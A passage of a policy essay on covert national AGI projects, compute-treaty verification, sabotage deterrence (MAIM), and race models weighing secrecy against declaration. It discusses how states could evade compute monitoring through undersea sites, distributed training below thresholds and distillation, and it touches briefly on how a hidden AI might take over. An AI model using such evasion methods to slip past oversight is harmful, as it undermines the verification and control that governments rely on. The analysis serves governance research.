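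A co-author replied that even a loose agreement with open research would be better than none, and invited proposals for a better decision procedure. He accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but thought the United States would then have more. This is a fair defence of the plan, but it doesn't make an agreement likely, and without one the estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% doesn't apply.

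### Data centers under the sea

In the engineering study *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could train a leading model on 100,000 H100e at the bottom of the sea. They concluded that a rich state could, but only with large costs and delays, and that doing so would make sense only if concealment mattered more than efficiency.

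Power and cooling are the easier parts of running a data center on the seabed, since undersea cables already carry gigawatts and seawater absorbs heat well. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Many repairs require someone to clean or reconnect a cable by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule underwater. The operator would need a lot of spare equipment and would still lose time.

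Experience with underwater data centers is limited. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a capsule on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Less than 1% failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The capsule drew 240 kilowatts and contained no AI chips, whereas the training run in the study would need 150 to 200 megawatts, over 600 times as much power.

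Teague and colleagues found that an undersea site is easiest to detect during construction and maintenance. Few shipyards can build large pressure vessels, and only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, so satellites can track both. A working site would be much harder to find, because its heat would usually disperse before noticeably warming the surface and its hum would resemble that of other electrical equipment at sea. But repair ships would have to keep returning, and their visits might reveal the site.

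The study suggests that a state would do better with an underground site or an ordinary industrial building than with an underwater site. Technicians can reach the machines in either, and deliveries to a factory attract little notice. These sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but they are easier to build unnoticed. This ranking is a judgment, because the study analyzed only the underwater option in detail.

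### Training across many small sites

The other study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), uses a simulator to test whether a developer could break an international ban on large training runs by spreading training across sites too small for regulators to monitor. Robi Rahman, who built the simulator, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have proposed such a ban.

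Normally, the chips in a training run exchange data constantly over very fast connections. In the methods he modeled, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then shares a compressed summary of its changes. An ordinary internet connection is enough for this, but the copies diverge between exchanges, and some of the work is wasted when the results are averaged. The waste grows with the number of sites, and in his examples the useful share of the computing falls from about 80% to as little as 15%.

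At ordinary internet speeds, distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one place. The models are also worse than that amount of computing would normally produce, because small sites lack the memory for a very large model. The simulated run that uses as much computing as OpenAI's GPT-5 produces a model only as good as one trained normally with less than a third of that computing.

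Rahman still concludes that a determined developer could exceed every compute limit in existing or proposed rules. This conclusion is well supported for small models and much less certain for large ones. The largest published run of this kind used about a hundredth of the computing that he expects to be feasible. The experiments behind his main efficiency figures had at most 16 copies of a model, and he extrapolates from them to as many as 250 times that number. He says these extrapolations are mostly pessimistic, but he also generously assumes that the developer has as much good training data as it wants.

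He expects internet monitoring to catch very little. Chip records are more promising, because a developer that wastes most of its computing power has to buy more chips. Whistleblowers, inspections, financial investigations and ordinary intelligence work would also still be effective, and slow training would give them more time to succeed.

### Why a hidden project may be too small to win

A leading open project would be far larger than any of these. The declared American project that Berg and Ho imagined would have 27 million H100e, 270 times as many as the underwater cluster. Their projected training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 2,000 times as much compute as the largest run that Rahman simulated.

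The AI Futures Project's rule is that ten times less compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower. The table applies this rule to Berg and Ho's 27 million H100e to show roughly what the difference in size would mean. Extending the rule beyond a factor of ten is an extrapolation, so the results show only the order of magnitude.

| Hidden compute | Size of the open project by comparison | Time to match one year of the open project's progress |
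|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e | 135 times larger | 46 years (14–84) |
| 500,000 H100e | 54 times larger | 22 years (9–37) |
| 1.5 million H100e | 18 times larger | 9 years (5–14) |
| 2.8 million H100e | 10 times larger | 6 years (3–8) |

The scenario's conclusion is similar. One reader worked out that its hidden Chinese project would take until about 2044 to build superintelligence, and asked why it needed more than ten years for work that the leading companies would have finished in one. An author answered that the project had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while the world had the equivalent of 200 million.

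A slow project has another problem if its rivals don't slow down. Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run worth attempting:

T = 1 ÷ (h + s + i)

Here h, s and i are the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending on AI. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. A developer who trains for longer than that will lose to one who starts later with better chips, better software and more money. A strict agreement that slowed all three kinds of growth would raise T to about two years. Such an agreement would make compute harder to hide, but it would also give a developer more time to use any compute that stayed hidden.

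Extra time also means extra risk. By the same six-times rule, a project with a tenth of the chips would still use 60% as many chip-years, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the years they run. Suppose the larger project had a 50% chance of exposure before it finished. The smaller project's chance would depend on where the danger came from:

- If the risk comes mostly from acquiring chips, it falls to about 7%.
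- If it depends on chip-years, because every running site can give itself away, it falls to about 34%.
- If it comes mostly from people who might talk in any given year, and the staff is the same size, it rises to about 98%.

For a project that lasts a decade or more, people are probably the greatest threat to secrecy. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons organization, had operated for about fifteen years when one of its directors defected. One critic of Plan A estimated, from intuition rather than calculation, that spies would have a better than 70% chance of uncovering a covert project in a world that took AI risk seriously. He also believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If he is right, a hidden project that ran until 2044 would have to replace all its chips at least twice, and each replacement would be another chance to get caught.

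How much a hidden project matters also depends on what everyone else has. The same critic wanted governments to dismantle the chip industry instead of letting it grow under supervision. An author replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, where legal projects have far more, but might be decisive if everyone else had stopped. The critic answered that a hidden AI would still need robots, factories and weapons to take over, and that others would notice it building them. Under Plan A, much of that equipment would already exist.

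### What better or stolen algorithms would change

Better algorithms would let a small project do more with the same chips. Rahman cites an estimate that software improvements now triple training efficiency each year. At that rate, a project with 1.5 million H100e could match what 27 million can do today after about two and a half years, and a project with 500,000 could do so after about three and a half. If an agreement slowed the improvement to 50% a year, as he assumes in his treaty scenario, the two projects would need about seven and ten years, respectively.

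This would get a hidden project to a fixed goal, such as AGI, but an open project that used the same improvements would stay just as far ahead. The hidden project could catch up only if it had a method that the open one lacked, or if the open one stopped. Under Plan A, the legal projects do stop for several years, at about the level of the best human experts.

Plan A would also give a cheating state many of the methods it needed, because companies would have to publish their research. The AI Futures Project accepts this, but wants progress to come mainly from adding chips, which a hidden project can't easily do, while regulators hold back new algorithms. It also wants to find ways to reward methods that work only at a very large scale. One commenter thought about 90% of algorithmic progress was already of this kind, which would leave a small project with little to gain from published research.

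Another commenter, by contrast, thought researchers would probably discover a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research. A third pointed out that such restrictions might not help against covert state projects. If American and Chinese officials both knew of the method and kept it from the public, each government could use it without the other's knowledge. Alexander likewise expects agreements of this kind to become impossible once a dangerous AI can be trained on a university's hardware, since anyone might be hiding a few such machines.

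Stolen weights would help even more, because a hidden cluster that would need decades to develop a leading model might be large enough to run many copies of one. The AI Futures Project also worries about distillation, in which a covert project trains its model to imitate a better one, and says it needs better ways to limit how much a project could gain from this. In both cases the hidden project would start close to the leaders' level but would have far fewer chips for improving the model further.

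## Choosing between secrecy and public declaration

A project small enough to escape detection may be too small to win the race to AGI, so a government has to ask whether secrecy is worth that disadvantage. The answer depends on how likely rivals are to find the project, how they would respond, and what the government could get by other means.

### Four options

- Full secrecy: the state conceals that the project exists.
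- A declared project with classified methods: the state announces the project but guards its algorithms, training data and weights.
- A declared project open to inspection: the state also lets foreigners check some of what the project does.
- No project: the state leaves AGI to companies, or agrees with other states that nobody should build it.

The main argument for full secrecy is that it protects against theft and sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney say they think China could very likely steal an American model today. They describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI projects, threatens massive retaliation for any attack on them, and makes it hard for a rival to tell how advanced the projects are or where to strike. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than relying on mutual threats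 of sabotage without clear rules.

Much of the protection that secrecy offers doesn't require hiding the project's existence. A thief needs the weights or the methods, and a state can guard both at a publicly known site. Hiding the project helps more against sabotage, because a rival can't attack a building it doesn't know about. It may also keep rivals from speeding up their own work. But the state then gives up the open purchases, public recruitment and emergency powers that would make the project large.

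A declared project with classified methods keeps those advantages. It can also discourage competitors by showing them how far behind they are. The objection is that it gives them a target. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that satellites would easily detect an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence in a desert compound, and that China would act before it succeeded.

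In the Lawfare article *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue against secret and centralized work. Matt Chessen is a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They think a secret project would concentrate power in a few hands, which is hard to reconcile with democracy, and would make the public distrust AI. They also think it would push the United States into a race to build power plants and data centers, which China builds faster. And they doubt that a government could contain knowledge that has already spread around the world.

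They would prefer a public, civilian program like Apollo. They would have it fund safety research, new energy supplies, education and practical uses of AI in fields such as medicine, because they expect a country to gain more from using AGI widely than from inventing it first.

The paper's best argument is the one about concentrated power, though it also applies to a declared project if only a few officials control it. The evidence on trust is weaker. The paper cites American nuclear power, which lost public support despite causing only 11 deaths in 70 years. It attributes that loss to fear of radiation and the association with nuclear weapons, but both would have existed even if the Manhattan Project had been public. Apollo is also an awkward model for avoiding a race, since it was part of the space race with the Soviet Union.

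Inspection could reassure rivals that a declared project is what the state claims it is. But rival inspectors who learn enough to confirm the claim may also learn things that would help their side in a conflict.

Having no project avoids most of these dangers. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Its model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and a complete pause carries none. The pause looks less attractive the more a winner could dominate the loser.

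A state doesn't get a pause just by declining to start its own project, because its companies may carry on. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race to AGI even when they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

### When secrecy pays

A simple rule shows how the chance of exposure affects the choice. Let S be the value to the government of finishing in secret, D the value of declaring the project at the start, and E the value of being exposed before completion. If the chance of exposure is p, secrecy is worth (1 − p)S + pE on average. That is more than D only if

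p < (S − D) ÷ (S − E)

If S is 10, D is 4 and E is −10, the limit is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. A project with a 3% risk of exposure each month passes that limit in about a year, when its total risk reaches 31%, and the total rises to 52% after two years. To stay under 30% for the two and a half years of Berg and Ho's scenario, the government would have to keep the monthly risk below about 1.2%.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the monthly risk or agreed on a scale for the payoffs, and changing either would change the answer a great deal.

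| Case | S | D | E | Limit on the chance of exposure | Time to reach it at 3% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10 | 4 | −10 | 30% | 12 months |
| Rivals do little when they find out | 10 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 30 months |
| Declaring the project invites sabotage | 10 | −2 | −10 | 60% | 30 months |
| Inspections make a declared project safer | 10 | 7 | −10 | 15% | 5 months |
| The hidden project is too small to achieve much | 6 | 4 | −10 | 13% | 4 months |

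The last row may be the most realistic for a project that has to stay within a few million H100e. The monthly risk could also be far below 3%. At 0.5%, a project would stay hidden for about seventeen years on average, not much longer than Biopreparat did, and its cumulative risk would reach the 30% limit after about six years.

The rule leaves out several things a government would care about. It treats exposure in the third month and exposure on the last day as equally bad, though by the last day a rival could do little. It treats exposure as all or nothing, though a rival might learn of a site but not its purpose. It also assumes that a project that stays secret succeeds, so S has to allow for technical failure.

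A government could also work in secret for six months, at a total risk of 17%, and then declare the project before the risk grew, much as Iran declared Fordow once it thought others knew. This option makes starting in secret more attractive than the rule suggests. However, the payoffs include only the government's own gains and losses, not the risk that the project imposes on other countries or the loss to citizens whose legislature never got to debate it.

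### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, bears on both D and E. They argue that no major power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence. If the rival kept control of it, the rival could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. So each power has reason to sabotage the other's project and should expect its own to be sabotaged. They consider this the default situation, which governments could make more stable.

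The mildest possible attack is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers spoil a training run. Training is unpredictable enough that the victim might mistake sabotage for bad luck. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state could bury its data center, but spies and hackers could still get in. By one estimate, burying it would also take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

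For any of this to work, a rival has to find the project, judge how close it is to something dangerous, and distinguish it from a data center that serves ordinary customers. Satellites and chip records help with the first task but much less with the other two, which was Arnold's criticism. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that a rival start with espionage and then use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Eventually, AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site was following the rules.

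The threat can't deter a government that is confident nobody will find its project, but it makes it riskier to declare one. In the table above, lowering D from 4 to −2 doubles the risk of exposure that a government should accept. A threat aimed at every visible project could therefore drive projects into hiding. It would favor declaration only if rivals left inspected projects alone.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, which is the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, other states must be able to monitor whether it does, and everyone must understand where the line is. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that this comes very late, that companies approach it in small steps, and that even developers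 can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A foreign government has to make these judgments from outside the company.

The plan to obtain inspections is also circular, in its view, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. It could threaten something else, such as ordinary data centers, but that would be closer to blackmail.

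MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project, because developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the essay draws on, the American and Chinese teams usually sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly, though the essay acknowledges that a few games are thin evidence. It proposes drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, which outsiders can see.

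Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and, like one critic of Plan A, point out that an AI project gives no signal as clear as a missile launch. A nuclear power also knows who attacked it and can be fairly sure of hitting back. Governments regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data center as an outrage, so a rival might hesitate until it was too late. Fear of retaliation might also deter an attack. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of an American superintelligence to the risk of a nuclear strike.

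In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the comparison with nuclear weapons misses the point because MAIM relies on preemption. A state only has to disable a project it considers an imminent threat. It doesn't have to survive a first strike or prove who attacked it.

They also say red lines needn't be precise. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken the grid down. They add that most forecasts put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would be enough time to act. Sabotage would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined state, they argue, because it would force the state to spend money on defenses. If the state kept hardening its project and refusing to talk, it would also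 reveal its intentions.

The reply is convincing on vague red lines, but the power grid is a poor guide to hidden projects. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, and only the response would be in doubt, whereas rivals might not notice a secret AGI project at all. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They may be right, but the risk is still a reason against secrecy, because a government that hides its project gives its rivals less information when they decide whether to attack.

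### What rivals might do after exposure

If the program is exposed, rivals might sabotage it, start a matching project, offer to negotiate, or do nothing effective. E is the average value of these outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. The figures in this table are invented, but they produce the −10 in the first example.

| Response | Chance | Payoff to the exposed state | Contribution to E |
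|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or war | 20% | −40 | −8.0 |
| Matching race | 40% | −8 | −3.2 |
| Negotiation | 20% | 2 | +0.4 |
| No effective response | 20% | 4 | +0.8 |

If the chance of sabotage were 5% and the other 15 percentage points went to "no effective response", E would rise to −3.4 and the limit on the chance of exposure would rise from 30% to 45%. A government that doubts its rivals would resort to sabotage will therefore accept a higher risk of exposure.

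History gives some support for each outcome. The United States bombed Iran's plant at Fordow, but only many years after its exposure. How close a program seems to completion may matter more than the fact that it exists. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state watches a weaker one arm, and the estimated time to completion predicts a preventive war better than the arming itself does. An AGI project that leaked early might therefore be fairly safe, but outsiders would find it very hard to estimate how much time was left.

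The Soviet satellite Sputnik is the best-known case of one country's progress prompting a rival to race to match it. Both superpowers already knew that the other had a satellite program, but the Americans had underestimated Soviet progress and weren't hurrying. The launch in October 1957 showed how far the Soviets had come, and that was enough for President Eisenhower to make the American program a priority again. The first American satellite reached orbit less than four months later.

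Rivals sometimes respond to a bigger threat than actually exists. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid buildup. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, while the United States had 40. The buildup continued anyway, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

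Negotiation is more likely if each side has something to offer. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is of certain sizes. Exposure of a secret project could help by showing both sides how large the gap is, but a government caught hiding a project will find it harder to persuade others to trust its promises.

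Countries also often do little when they suspect a secret program. South Africa worked on nuclear weapons from 1971 and had six by 1990. When it refused inspections, the United States grew suspicious and stopped selling it nuclear fuel, but neither superpower went much further. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit secrecy with preventing a race. That is possible, but South Africa's neighbors had no nuclear programs to race against it. Superpowers would have much more to fear from each other's AGI projects.

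### Whether it is safer for rivals to know

A government that declares its project still has to decide how much of its progress to reveal. Openness might calm a rival, or it might lead the rival to cut corners to catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem.

In the model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as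 bad as a disaster.

The model compares three situations: nobody knows anyone's capability, each team knows only its own, or everybody knows everything. For two teams, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

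Risk falls as μ rises, because a team can then gain little by skimping on safety. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. When they are private, only a weak team takes risks, and it wins only if its competitors are weak too. Private knowledge is therefore safer in the second and third rows. At lower enmity, public knowledge can be safer, as in the last row.

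Total ignorance is the safest case, but no government can choose it, because it would also have to be ignorant of its own ability. The practical comparison is therefore between the last two columns. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust the teams would need to reach any agreement.

Emery-Xu and colleagues reexamined the result for two states. They dropped the assumption that the higher score always wins, because research involves luck. In their version, state 1 wins with a probability of

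e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 50. The earlier model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

The change reverses much of the earlier warning about openness. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads are very decisive and enmity is high. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer until m, which measures how decisive small leads are, reaches 6. States compete less hard when they learn they are far apart, and if they learn they are close, they gain too little from cutting corners to risk a disaster.

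It isn't clear whether a race to AGI would favor secrecy or openness. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leads to be more decisive when a technology improves on an existing one and the way forward is well understood. That would fit a race to train larger versions of today's models. If AGI needs a new idea, luck matters more and openness looks better.

Both models also assume that everyone knows a race is under way, so they cover a state that hides its progress but not one that hides the whole project. Full secrecy has an advantage the models don't capture, because a rival that doesn't know about the project may not race. That advantage would last only until the project was exposed, and the rival might then respond in a panic. In both models, states choose their safety levels once and can't sabotage each other or change course when they learn something new.

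### Proving that there is no project

A state can also suffer when rivals fear a project it doesn't have. Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb because he feared a German one. In 1947 he told Newsweek that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. Germany could hardly have reassured him during the war. Even a peaceful government would find it difficult to reassure a rival, because it would have to show that no project is hidden anywhere the rival hasn't looked.

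A search that finds nothing lowers suspicion but never removes it. If the search would find 60% of covert projects, a rival that thought a secret project was 10% likely would lower its estimate to about 4%. A rival that started at 50% would still be at 29%. To get down to 5%, it would need a search that finds about 95% of projects. So the more suspicious a country is at the start, the harder it is to reassure. When American officials looked for the Chinese project that Sam Altman described in 2017, they could report only that they had found no evidence of it.

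Fudenberg and Koh show how secrecy can keep a race going even if both sides want to stop. Their model has two firms, though they suggest it may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. Each firm earns more the further it develops its technology, but the further the leader gets, the greater the risk of a disaster that ruins both. Past a certain point, each would rather stop if the other did too. If each can see exactly how far the other has got, they stop by that point, because each knows that the other will notice and stop too.

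The outcome changes if news of a stop arrives late. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware of this, keeps going and adds to the danger. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Distrust has a similar effect. Each firm may suspect that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. If trust is low, the firms always race to disaster, and if it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race forever. With moderate trust, faster news of what the rival is doing can do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe again only when news is fast enough.

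The model makes the firms' problem easier by assuming that a firm that stops never restarts and that news of a stop is always true. A government could pause a project and restart it later, or announce a pause and move the work elsewhere, and its rival would have to allow for both.

Rivals can also disbelieve a declaration. A state with a large hidden project would have good reason to announce a smaller one, because the smaller one would explain its chip purchases, guards and missing researchers. A suspicious rival therefore learns almost nothing from the announcement, since the state would be about equally likely to make it whether or not the larger project existed. Inspecting the declared site doesn't settle the matter either. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors in Iraq saw what the country had declared but missed its undeclared weapons work.

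The American government has made its declarations easier to misread by comparing the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project and calling AI "Super Intelligence". An analyst in Beijing who already suspected a secret program could take both as hints of one. A count of all the chips in a country would be more reassuring than a tour of one data center, but would also reveal far more about the country's economy and armed forces.

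### How much doubt is acceptable

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three such inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about other matters, including how the inspections would work, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

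Neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from seismology. Suppose there were 70 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors picked among them at random. If a state secretly tested one bomb, inspectors would have a 4% chance of visiting the right place with three inspections and a 10% chance with seven. If it tested five bombs, their chances of catching at least one would be 20% and 42%. Seven inspections are better than three, but science can't determine whether 42% is enough. That depends on how much harm five secret tests could do, how badly a state would suffer if caught, and what the other side would gain from the treaty.

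Opponents of the ban also used the doubt to argue against it. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that opponents chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheating state and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters emphasized how hard it would be to hide a test this way and what would happen to a state that was caught.

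He expects the same argument over AI. His example is an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. The two governments would have to decide how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably, and how soon. The AI Futures Project's estimate that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute doesn't settle whether an American president should sign. Advisers could disagree about whether even 1.4% is tolerable, because the legal projects would be much larger but better algorithms might make that share enough to build AGI.

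More inspection has a drawback, because inspectors can also spy. To check that a training run was below the limit, they might ask how many chips a site has, how the chips are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power in a crisis. Better analysis tools make cheating easier to detect, but they also extract more secrets from the same records. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and the doubt leads critics on the other side to demand more access.

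He proposes monitoring equipment that reveals whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, with a record that lets the inspected state check what information the inspectors took away. He also wants both countries to test this equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this with equipment to monitor nuclear tests, but it took two decades. For AI, he thinks the joint tests would have to run in short cycles and the equipment would have to raise an alarm during a training run. An inspector who arrives after the state has trained and copied the model can only report what happened.

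All of this assumes both governments want an agreement. Daley thinks they might want one if neither expected a small lead to last, since each would then gain from an early warning about the other. A government that believed it was about to win for good would have no reason to give that warning. Negotiators could also do what they did in 1963 and leave out whatever they couldn't verify. An AI agreement would then exclude small clusters and new algorithms, which a covert project could hide most easily.
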